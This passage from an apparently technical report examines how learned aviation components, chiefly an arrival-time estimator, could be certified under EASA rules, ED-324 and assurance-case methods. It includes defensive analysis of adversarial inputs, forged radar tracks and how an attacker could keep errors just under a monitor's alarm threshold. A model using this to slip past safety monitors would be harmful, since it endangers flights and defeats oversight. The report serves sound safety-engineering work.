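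The draft also allows evidence from "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data without controlling anything. EUROCONTROL's live trial of its PETA arrival predictions came close to this, since none of the users who answered the survey had used the predictions to make an operational decision. Such a trial can reveal the effects of a change in season or traffic, but it tests interference only if some happens to occur, and it hardly tests deliberate attack.

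### NPA 2025-07 and the EU AI Act

The concept papers feed into a formal rulemaking task, RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 2 the basis for the work. The first result, NPA 2025-07, covers only AI that assists or cooperates with people, according to Ryan, so it does not extend to Level 3. Its general standards deal with assurance, ethics and human factors.

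Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in an aviation-training publication, gives EASA's account of the proposal. Organizations would have to define each system's operational domain and keep training, validation and test data independent of one another. They would also have to verify performance and robustness before use, monitor measurable indicators in service, and keep traceable records. The proposal also covers unintended behaviour and data from outside the intended domain. It would initially limit how critical an AI system may be, and it would not allow a certified system to keep learning during operation.

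The ban on learning in service suits an argument that depends on frozen weights, but an arrival estimator trained on summer flights would have to be retrained to adapt to winter ones, and each retrained version would go through a controlled and documented change. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a frozen model with adaptive prediction ranges, which widen after misses, because the published output changes with experience even though the weights stay the same.

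EASA also presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that these requirements reach aviation through EASA's rules. Section 2 includes Article 15, which calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Aviation's safety standards, by contrast, barely mention adversarial examples.

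The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Council gave its final approval in late June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). In an opinion piece, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to one change, which removes machinery from the rules that apply directly to high-risk systems. The European Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the machinery regulation, and Ståhl and Romani fear a gap in protection until then.

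The machinery sector is moving towards the arrangement aviation already has, in which a sector's own rules contain the AI requirements. The most important date for an aircraft developer is therefore that of EASA's final rules. A regulatory gap is also less of a concern in aviation, because rule 25.1309 and the other certification requirements apply in the meantime whether or not a function uses AI.

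EASA's second proposal is meant to connect the general specifications to individual domains such as airworthiness and air traffic management. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the first proposal as only the initial step of the task. Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to comments on that first proposal.

### The joint industry standard

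ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to supply the development process for learned models that DO-178C lacks. EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it through a joint committee that began work in 2019. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), given at an FAA meeting in August 2025, reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the publication date as 31 December 2026. The text is still in draft, and the committee is due to meet on 7 December.

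The first issue of the standard will cover airborne and ground systems, but only models that are trained by supervised learning and stop learning before use. Engineers first assess the possible effects of a failure, and they may not use the standard if those effects require more assurance than Level C for airborne systems, or than the corresponding levels, AL3 and SWAL2, for ground systems.

| Function | Within the first issue? |
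|---|---|
| Advisory arrival estimate, Level D | Yes |
| Arrival estimate that sets the aircraft's speed, Level C | Yes |
| Supervised network with full elevator authority, Level A | No, too critical |
| Controller trained by reinforcement learning | No, wrong type of learning |
| Adaptive controller that learns in flight | No, still learning |

The standard centres on the machine-learning constituent, a bounded unit made up of one or more models and the data processing they need. A constituent may contain several hardware and software items or form part of a single item. Conventional standards still apply to the rest of the system. For the Singapore estimator, the constituent would include the step that converts raw values to ranks, so a team verifying the network would also have to assess the conversion table.

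The presentation describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors. The protection this gives depends on the thresholds. A rare 95-second shift would barely change the mean error, so an estimator could produce one and still meet a limit on the mean. Limiting the largest error within a perturbation set would require someone to search for such shifts.

The first issue of ED-324 does not cover information security, although the Aerospace Industries Association asked in 2024 for it to be included. A subgroup formed in July 2025 is studying the gap, and EUROCAE plans to publish a report on it by the end of 2026. EASA's concept paper includes a security assessment, so an applicant who followed only ED-324 would meet much of what EASA asks for on development errors but would still have to address attacks.

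EASA's draft guidance already covers reinforcement learning, but EUROCAE plans its gap analysis on the subject for June 2027. Developers of learned controllers therefore have objectives but no agreed industry process for meeting them.

### Project by project in the United States

The FAA has also issued initial guidance on AI, but its approach is still clearest in the Level D issue paper for the Collins cruise-altitude network. Later projects can build on the decisions in that paper, whereas EASA starts from general objectives.

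The difference between EASA and the FAA is smaller in practice than it sounds, because EASA also applies its objectives through project documents while its rules are in draft. But a developer of an arrival estimator in Europe can read in advance that EASA will ask about stability across the whole ODD, whereas in the United States the question comes up only if one of the parties raises it. The FAA's method has the advantage of testing requirements on a real product before they become general, and it starts where a mistake would do little harm. ED-324 is similarly cautious, and a final version could give both agencies a common text.

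### Objections from pilots and developers

Pilots' organizations have been the sharpest critics of NPA 2025-07. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that rules should not appear to give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It considers systems unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control if nobody can follow their reasoning. In December 2025, it and the international pilots' federation argued in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* that humans must keep full control and accountability in all operations.

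Taken literally, the objection to opaque systems would exclude most neural networks. As of Ryan's September report, EASA had not published formal replies to the comments, but its public statements suggest that it would cap criticality, forbid learning in service, and require explanations that help operators recognize a system's limits. The disagreement is about whether a tested and bounded domain can replace an understanding of how each output arises. For an arrival estimate, a bound seems more useful. A controller who knew that the model gave great weight to ground speed still would not know if that speed was false, but a proved limit on the resulting error would hold either way.

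The association also warns that an AI system may produce no output, or an unfounded one, when it reaches the edge of its domain. Regressors are prone to the second fault. An arrival model will return a number for an aircraft at 600 NM just as it does for one at 120 NM, so a separate check has to detect inputs outside the domain.

Werner and colleagues raise a different complaint, that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes to meet them. EASA has responded mainly through research projects, including MLEAP. Leaving methods open lets applicants use better verifiers as they appear, but it also leaves them to make the choices that the result depends on.

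### Who chooses the limits for an arrival estimator

Under both the EASA guidance and the draft standard, the limit on a model's error comes from what the system can accept. Belkacem and colleagues describe performance requirements that pass from the system down to the model. The planner's designers would therefore decide how wrong an estimate may be, say 60 seconds, and the machine-learning team would have to meet that limit.

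Who should define the perturbation set is less settled. The ODD can describe disturbances to the inputs, but the applicant writes the ODD and has a reason to keep the disturbances small. The illustrative estimator's predicted arrival time shifts by 95 seconds when the distance is wrong by 1 NM and the speed by 10 knots. If the shift grows in proportion to the errors, halving both error limits reduces it to about 48 seconds, and the model passes without being changed.

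An authority could guard against this by asking for the source of every limit. EASA's distinction between regular and adverse inputs suggests two sets of limits. The first might allow ordinary errors of 0.1 NM and 2 knots, which change the arrival time given by the exact formula by about 6 seconds. The second would cover the effects of interference and forgery, including false tracks that drift slowly. Surveillance engineers could justify the first set from measured accuracy, but the second needs the security team, and the first issue of ED-324 does not cover security.

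| Demand | Evidence that could count | Difficulty for the Singapore model |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Errors on independent flights, with a bound | Four test days from the same month as the training data |
| Stability | Proofs for ordinary errors throughout the ODD | Too many combinations of thirteen inputs |
| Robustness | Searches over false tracks, with local proofs where possible | No limit between the points examined |
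| Correct implementation | The same checks on the installed version | Conversion table and rounding included |

If the tolerance is tighter than the unavoidable error, a stability requirement alone would also rank a model that always answers 18 minutes above the exact formula. That model would fail the generalization requirement because its estimates for ordinary flights would be poor, but a model with a milder form of the same insensitivity could pass both. The applicant can prevent this by stating the unavoidable error separately and limiting the error that the learned model adds. For arrival times, the authority would also have to accept a method for estimating that added error.

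## Fitting a learned component into an assurance case

To argue from a limit on a model's error that an aircraft or an airport is safe, someone must also show that the limit is tight enough for the intended use, that the inputs stay within the range it covers, and that something catches the remaining errors. An assurance case sets out this reasoning so that other people can check it.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

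Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, define assurance as justified confidence that a system has the qualities it needs, such as reliability or safety. An assurance case has four main ingredients:

- A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the estimate is never more than 60 seconds wrong".
- An argument explains why a claim follows from smaller claims.
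- Evidence, such as a test result or a proof, supports the smallest claims directly.
- An assumption is a statement that the case relies on without proving it, such as "radar positions are correct".

A defeater is a fact that makes a claim false or removes the reason to believe it. For example, if a team tested a model on the same flights it used for training, the model might still be accurate, but the test would no longer be a reason to think so.

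Asaadi and colleagues note that safety cases have already persuaded regulators to accept novel operations that lack settled rules, such as drone flights beyond the pilot's sight.

### A case for the arrival estimator

Suppose controllers use the learned arrival time to plan landings, a function on the aircraft uses it to adjust speed, and the tolerance for error is 60 seconds. The top claim of the assurance case is that no arrival-time error beyond this tolerance causes an unsafe clearance from a controller or an unsafe command to the aircraft. The estimator may still make errors larger than 60 seconds, provided that something stops them from having an unsafe effect.

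The argument has two branches, and at least one must hold for every aircraft at every moment. In the first, the inputs are good enough and the model is stable, so the error stays within 60 seconds. In the second, the error is larger, but a monitor detects it and a safe fallback takes over.

If the inputs are wrong by no more than 1 NM and 10 knots, the unavoidable error is at most 37 seconds. The model can then add no more than 23 seconds.

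| Subclaim | Evidence needed | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Input integrity: errors stay within 1 NM and 10 knots, or the system rejects the data | Measured accuracy of surveillance, trials with false tracks | A slow, consistent drift where no radar can reveal it |
| Model stability: the model adds at most 23 seconds | Searches and proofs on the installed version | One realistic input with a larger added error |
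| Detection: a monitor flags any error above 60 seconds before anyone uses the estimate | Tests with deliberately inserted errors, rates of missed and false alarms | An error that the monitor's own calculation shares |
| Fallback: the replacement is safe and available in time | Tests of the switch, accuracy of the conventional estimate | False inputs or a computer fault that also affects the fallback |

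The illustrative model adds 58 seconds, which defeats the stability subclaim, so for this input the case depends entirely on detection and fallback. The developers could retrain the model, reduce the permitted input errors by improving surveillance, or show that the other two subclaims are strong enough.

### Checks, limits and a trusted fallback

A domain check rejects inputs outside the stated ranges, but it would accept the false 121 NM and 390 knots.

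Output limits catch absurd estimates. A limit of 14 to 20 minutes for aircraft near 120 NM and 400 knots would block an estimate of one hour but allow the illustrative model's 19 minutes 35 seconds. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (Mell, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes how to build such limits into a network so that no choice of weights can break them. The network combines several predictors, each restricted to outputs within certain limits. The final output is a weighted average of theirs, with zero weight for any predictor that could break a limit applying to the current input. In this example, the remaining predictors can only produce estimates between 14 and 20 minutes, so their average must also fall in that range.

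Mell and colleagues tested the method on a simplified collision-avoidance system. An ordinary network gave unsafe advice for 0.22% of inputs in one data set and 0.20% in another. The new design reduced both figures to zero. Accuracy fell from 96.87% to 96.69% on the first data set and rose from 93.89% to 94.78% on the second. The number of predictors can double with each extra rule, although many combinations of rules never occur in practice. For an arrival estimator, the limits would apply to the reported distance and speed, so false reports could still produce a wrong estimate within the permitted range.

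In a simplex architecture, a monitor watches a complex function and a switch replaces it with a simpler, trusted one when the monitor finds a problem. The safety argument then rests mainly on the monitor, the switch and the simple function, which engineers can develop by conventional methods. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) adds that the monitor must not affect the system it watches.

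The system also has to switch in time. An aircraft that speeds up because of the 95-second error closes on the one ahead at about 0.6 NM a minute, so with 1 NM of spare distance the system has about 100 seconds to detect the error, switch and slow the aircraft down. Switching back and forth could change the estimate by almost a minute each time and reverse the planned landing order, so the system should stay with the fallback until the two estimates have agreed for some time.

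Not every error needs a response: an estimate that is 95 seconds wrong does little harm if no other aircraft is due within ten minutes. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) argue in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* that a monitor needs data on the system's circumstances as well as the component's output. Their monitor for a taxiing aircraft forecasts whether it will stray more than 5 metres from the centreline, and uses the pessimistic end of the forecast. It does not need the learned component's weights, which helps companies that buy the component from a supplier. However, the monitor is itself a neural network and needs its own assurance, whereas a comparison of two arrival times is simple enough to verify conventionally.

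A controller or pilot can be the last layer of protection, but only if they can compare the learned estimate with something else, such as a conventional estimate displayed beside it.

### What a 60-second comparison catches

A physics-based estimate, such as distance divided by speed, is a natural check on a learned one. Suppose the system computes both from the same reported data and raises an alarm when they differ by more than 60 seconds. In each row below, the aircraft is actually 120 NM away and flying at 400 knots.

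| Situation | Formula | Learned model | Difference | Alarm? | Learned model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data, perfect model | 18 min 37 s | 18 min 37 s | 0 s | No | 37 s |
| False data, illustrative model | 18 min 37 s | 19 min 35 s | 58 s | No | 95 s |
| False data, model that adds 80 s | 18 min 37 s | 19 min 57 s | 80 s | Yes | 117 s |
| Distance has drifted by 10 NM, perfect model | 19 min 30 s | 19 min 30 s | 0 s | No | 90 s |
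| True data, controllers will add a two-minute turn | 18 min 0 s | 20 min 0 s | 120 s | Yes | 0 s |

The comparison detects only added errors above 60 seconds, so it misses the illustrative model's 58-second added error. It cannot detect the unavoidable error because both calculations contain it. An attacker who knows the threshold can search for an added error just below it. The largest undetected late error within the perturbation set is therefore 37 + 60 = 97 seconds.

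A tighter threshold gives a useful guarantee:

total error ≤ |learned − formula| + |formula − truth|

If the alarm sounds whenever the learned estimate and the formula differ by more than 23 seconds, and the formula is wrong by at most 37 seconds, then any estimate that passes the check is within 60 seconds of the truth. This argument requires no proof about the network, but it does require the formula to be exact when its input data are correct, which is realistic only for an aircraft that flies straight in at constant speed. If turns and speed changes add another 23 seconds to the formula's error, the 60-second limit leaves no room for the learned estimate to differ from the formula. If the formula were accurate enough for such a tight check, there would be little reason to use the learned model.

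Giving the formula independent data helps more than tightening the alarm threshold. If the formula uses a correct radar track, it gives 18 minutes, which differs from the illustrative model's estimate by the full 95 seconds, so the 60-second alarm sounds. The alarm would also sound for the 10 NM drift.

### False alarms

The last row of the table is a false alarm, because the learned model allows for the usual turn and the formula does not. Such differences are the main reason to use a learned model, so a strict comparison tends to reject it where it is most useful.

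Suppose that on correct data the difference between the two estimates is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. With 40 aircraft and one estimate a second, the thresholds would work as follows.

| Alarm threshold | Correct-data estimates flagged | Flagged estimates per day | Largest undetected late error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 s | 44% | 1.5 million | 60 s |
| 60 s | 4.6% | 160,000 | 97 s |
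| 120 s | 0.006% | 220 | 157 s |

Successive estimates for one flight are similar, so these alarms would cluster on far fewer flights than one would expect from the counts. Requiring a disagreement to last ten seconds before it triggers an alarm would remove alarms from brief disagreements but delay every real alarm by ten seconds. A threshold that varies with distance and direction would also help, because the model and the formula should disagree less as an aircraft nears the runway.

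The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Automatically using the conventional estimate for a few minutes loses some accuracy, while asking a controller to investigate takes attention away from traffic. An attacker could also trigger false alarms by forging sudden position jumps. This could force every aircraft in an area onto the fallback, so the fallback has to be safe for all of them at once.

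### Why failure probabilities do not multiply

Suppose the learned estimate is dangerously wrong on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 100 errors that testers insert at random. Multiplying the two gives one undetected dangerous error in 100,000 flights. The correct calculation is

P(both fail) = P(estimate wrong) × P(monitor misses, given that the estimate is wrong)

The monitor's chance of missing an error is one in 100 only if real errors resemble those inserted to test it. If the errors come from a slowly drifting position that both calculations use, the monitor misses nearly all of them, and the rate of undetected errors could be close to one in 1,000. If an attacker causes the drift, that rate no longer applies, because the attacker decides how often the drift happens.

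Using several learned models does not avoid the problem. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, calculates the failure rate of models that vote. If three independent models each fail on 1% of inputs, at least two fail together on about 0.03%. Dalla Corte warns that this is optimistic when the models' errors are correlated. In tests by Hashemi and colleagues, at least 78% of the inputs designed to cause errors in one trajectory predictor also caused errors in another. If the three models shared errors at that rate, at least two would fail together on 0.78% of inputs or more, about 26 times the rate for independent models.

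A sounder argument lists each thing an attacker or a fault could control, along with a protection that would still work. Satellite interference can make both arrival times wrong, but radar still measures the true position. A corrupted weather feed could distort both calculations without affecting radar positions, so detecting it requires a second source of wind data. A fault in a shared computer could stop the estimator, the monitor and the fallback together. If no protection remains for one of these causes, the assurance case has a gap, however small the multiplied probability looks.

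### EUROCONTROL's climb-and-descent case

EUROCONTROL has drafted part of an assurance case for a related model. *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021) assesses a neural network that predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend. A program named Curtain uses these rates to calculate each flight's path through space and time, and other EUROCONTROL systems use the calculated paths.

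The document is a "safety support case". Its top claim is that three EUROCONTROL services will continue to behave as specified. The air traffic services that use the results must themselves argue that flights will be safe.

Krastev and technical staff examined how the network or Curtain could fail and what each failure would do to the services.

| Service | Effect when one or a few flights have wrong paths | Effect when many or all do |
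|---|---|---|
| Flight planning | Incorrect or partial flight-plan data | Total interruption |
| Flow management | Incorrect traffic-demand data | Total interruption |
| Assignment of transponder codes | Incorrect codes | Total interruption |

The analysis produced 18 requirements. The main protection resembles a simplex architecture. Curtain must check each prediction against set criteria, detect incorrect ones and have another way to calculate the rate, for example from EUROCONTROL's existing aircraft-performance tables. Other requirements cover learning assurance, testing, computer load and an alarm for slow predictions. The network must also handle up to 100 requests a second.

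EASA includes the same project as a use case in its 2024 concept paper. That account follows the objectives of December 2021, so it may describe an earlier stage of the project. EASA classes the network as Level 1 because the network only improves information that people or other systems use. EASA also estimates that EUROCONTROL calculates about 300 million flight paths a day, or roughly 3,500 a second. If each path needed one prediction, EUROCONTROL would need at least 35 copies of a network that handles 100 requests a second. People could not review every path at that rate, although Krastev notes that operators can check whether a path is realistic.

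The two documents contain several potential defeaters:

- **Errors on many flights.** Krastev assumes that successive wrong predictions for different flights "cannot occur", because testing will find design faults. But a wrong value in shared data could affect many flights without any design fault.
- **Shared computing.** The network and Curtain use the same memory, disk and processors. EASA adds that the network runs inside the same process as the path calculation, to save time. A crash there could take the fallback down with it.
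- **Shared information.** One of the network's ten inputs is a climb rate from the flight's existing calculated profile. A mistake in that profile could therefore affect both the network and a check that compares it with the conventional rate.
- **Average accuracy.** The requirement for normal operation is that the network should "in general" improve accuracy, which does not limit its worst error.

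The evidence on accuracy is more encouraging. The developers trained and tested the network on about 370 million data points from nearly three years of flights. When they replayed three days of 2020 traffic, the average of a network-wide measure improved by 4.6% to 6.1% and its maximum by 8.5% to 11%. However, they chose the test points at random, so points from one flight may be in both the training and test sets. EASA also reports that the developers removed climb rates above 1,000 feet a minute as unrealistic. Airliners often climb faster than that, and the removal affected only about 0.1% of the data, so the 1,000-foot figure is probably a misprint. A reviewer would still need to find out which limit the software used.

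The security assessment covers only the development phase. It treats poisoned training data as a solved problem because the training system is isolated, and it accepts the risk of someone stealing the model because the organization would lose nothing of value. But a stolen copy would let an attacker search for damaging inputs. The assessment mentions attacks that feed a model misleading inputs but does not rate them as a specific risk.

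EASA says that the network's robustness "remains to be investigated". It suggests tests with an unknown airport or aircraft type, which are abnormal rather than adversarial inputs. If the network fails such tests, the conventional calculation is supposed to keep the service running.

Krastev's table of evidence for the 18 requirements is blank. The evidence was to follow in a later software release, if EUROCONTROL decided to use the network. The draft is therefore a good example of how to identify failures and assign protections, but it does not yet show that the protections work.

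### NASA's list of evidence

Agogino and colleagues list six kinds of evidence that an assurance case for a learned component needs at a minimum. The table adds examples for the arrival estimator.

| Heading | Example for the arrival estimator |
|---|---|
| System and operating context | Ranges of distance, speed and weather, checked against real traffic |
| Requirements | A tolerance that is consistent with the permitted input errors |
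| Data | Flights from every season and direction, with verified landing times |
| Performance | An explanation of how the chosen error measure relates to safety |
| Architecture | The monitor, the fallback and the reasons for choosing the model |
| Verification | Searches, proofs and tests, repeated on the installed version |

Before training anything, a developer can check whether a set of requirements is realizable, meaning that some system could meet all of them for every possible input. Suppose the requirements call for estimates within 30 seconds of the true time to arrival, despite errors of up to 1 NM in distance and 10 knots in speed. If the reported values are 120 NM and 400 knots, the true time could be anywhere from 17 minutes 25 seconds to 18 minutes 37 seconds. Any estimate could therefore be wrong by at least 36 seconds, so no estimator can meet the requirement.

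The report also describes inputs, called singularities, at which a model need not be robust. In an arrival estimator, these might lie on the boundary between two clusters of landing times, where the correct answer changes abruptly. Exempting them from a stability proof is reasonable, but an attacker would look there first, so the monitor and fallback must cover them.

The list mainly covers neural networks that stop learning before use, rather than boosted-tree estimators such as PETA. It also does not specify how much evidence is enough or how that amount should rise with the possible harm, so two developers could produce every item on the list and still have cases of very different strength.

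### Putting numbers on confidence

Asaadi and colleagues tried to quantify part of an assurance case. They distinguish an assurance property, such as "the sensor is accurate", from an assurance measure, which assigns a probability to the property. Their example is a network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing drone is from the centreline. They trained it on simulated images of clear days at noon.

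They then trained a second model, a Gaussian process, to predict the first network's error on each image and the uncertainty of that prediction. They trained it on 600 of 5,600 images, taken at noon in clear and overcast conditions. On other images from those conditions, 68% of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. A bell curve would give 68% and 95%, so errors more than two standard deviations from the prediction were nearly twice as common as the model implied.

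The predicted uncertainty rose in fog and in the evening, which suggests that it could warn of unfamiliar conditions. It also rose in the first 350 or so images of one clear-day run, where some errors still fell outside the widened range.

The study measured only accuracy, in a simulator, and left robustness for later work. An adversarial input can be very close to familiar data, so a method that relies on similarity to past cases may assign high confidence to a wrong output. Asaadi and colleagues also had no accuracy requirement to test against, and they did not link the sensor's uncertainty to the chance of the aircraft leaving the runway.

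Dalla Corte's thesis starts from safety requirements instead. Its example is a hypothetical system that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. A neural network uses the last 12 seconds of flight data to predict how the latitude and longitude will change over the next 10 seconds. Losing the guidance is a minor failure, but misleading guidance is a major one, which leads to Level C. A conventional program switches the network off when inputs leave their stated ranges, such as a ground speed of 120 to 160 knots.

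The main measure is the exceedance rate, the share of outputs with an error above a threshold. Dalla Corte proposes these limits for a network whose misleading output is a major failure:

- Over the whole test set, the rate must be at most 5%, minus an allowance for performance on new data.
- In the conditions where the network does worst, the rate must be at most 7.5%.
- The threshold must be no larger than the error that the operation can tolerate.

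The second limit improves on average error because it exposes weak regions. The allowance for new data is also demanding. Dalla Corte suggests calculating it with a standard formula that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong. For the roughly 1,070 independent flights in the Singapore test set, the allowance would be 6.8 percentage points, which is more than the whole 5%, so even a test with no exceedances would fail. Passing would take about 2,000 flights with no exceedances.

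The tolerance in the example, 0.2 NM, is much less demanding. Dalla Corte derives it from a navigation standard for approaches. At 140 knots the helicopter travels 0.39 NM in 10 seconds, so a network that always predicted half the true movement would stay within the tolerance. The rule sets only a maximum, so a developer could choose a stricter threshold, but the three limits don't require one.

The thesis also explores how to convert an exceedance rate into failures per flight hour. At five outputs a second, a 5% rate means 900 exceedances an hour. If a failure requires seven exceedances in a row, and each is independent, the rate falls to about 2 failures per million flight hours, below the limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major failures. But seven outputs take only 1.4 seconds, and a false position usually lasts much longer, so one bad output makes the next six likely. The exceedances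 are therefore not independent, and the calculation fails for the same reason as multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels. Dalla Corte calls independence a strong assumption and keeps this conversion out of the main method.

### The Overarching Properties

The Overarching Properties approach offers another way to organize a case. A group that included the FAA, NASA and industry developed it in the late 2010s as a possible alternative to following a detailed standard such as DO-178C. An applicant has to argue that the product has three properties:

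- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do matches what people actually need from it.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

For the arrival estimator, intent covers the 60-second tolerance, the operating domain and the permitted input errors. Correctness covers the searches, proofs and tests of the estimator's behaviour within those limits. If the description of intent omits satellite interference, a correct estimator could still be unsafe.

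Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network. In conventional software, an engineer can often find code that no requirement calls for and examine its effect. In a network, the weights that cause a 95-second shift also produce the good estimates, so there is no separate part to examine. An applicant would have to limit the output over the whole domain or rely on a monitor and fallback outside the network.

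This approach suits learned components because it does not require traceable code or structural coverage, which mean little for a neural network. But it gives applicants and regulators less help in deciding when an argument is good enough. NASA's list could supply much of the evidence, but neither approach sets a standard for how much is enough.

### Arguing backward from the answer

Critics object that an assurance case can rationalize a decision already made, because a team that wants approval starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for evidence that fits. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that this invites confirmation bias, and that analysts should try to show how a system could be unsafe. A standard example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard.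 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because those preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe.

The EUROCONTROL draft lists the assumption that successive wrong predictions cannot occur and justifies it with tests that nobody had yet reported. Krastev is open about the missing evidence, but a hurried reader could mistake the assumption for a finding.

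Defenders of assurance cases reply that detailed standards have the same weakness. A team can report 100% structural coverage of a network that contains large errors, and the problem may be harder to spot in a completed checklist than in a written argument. With an explicit case, a critic can at least see which assumption to attack. This reply is persuasive only if someone with the knowledge, time and authority to reject the case reads it.

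Other replies change how teams prepare the case. Teams can record possible defeaters beside each claim, have independent reviewers look for more, and fix the pass criteria before seeing the results. For the arrival estimator, the team would specify in advance that an added error above 23 seconds defeats the stability subclaim. The illustrative model's added error of 58 seconds would then count as a failure, and anyone who later wanted to raise the tolerance to 100 seconds would have to justify the change based on the landing planner's requirements.
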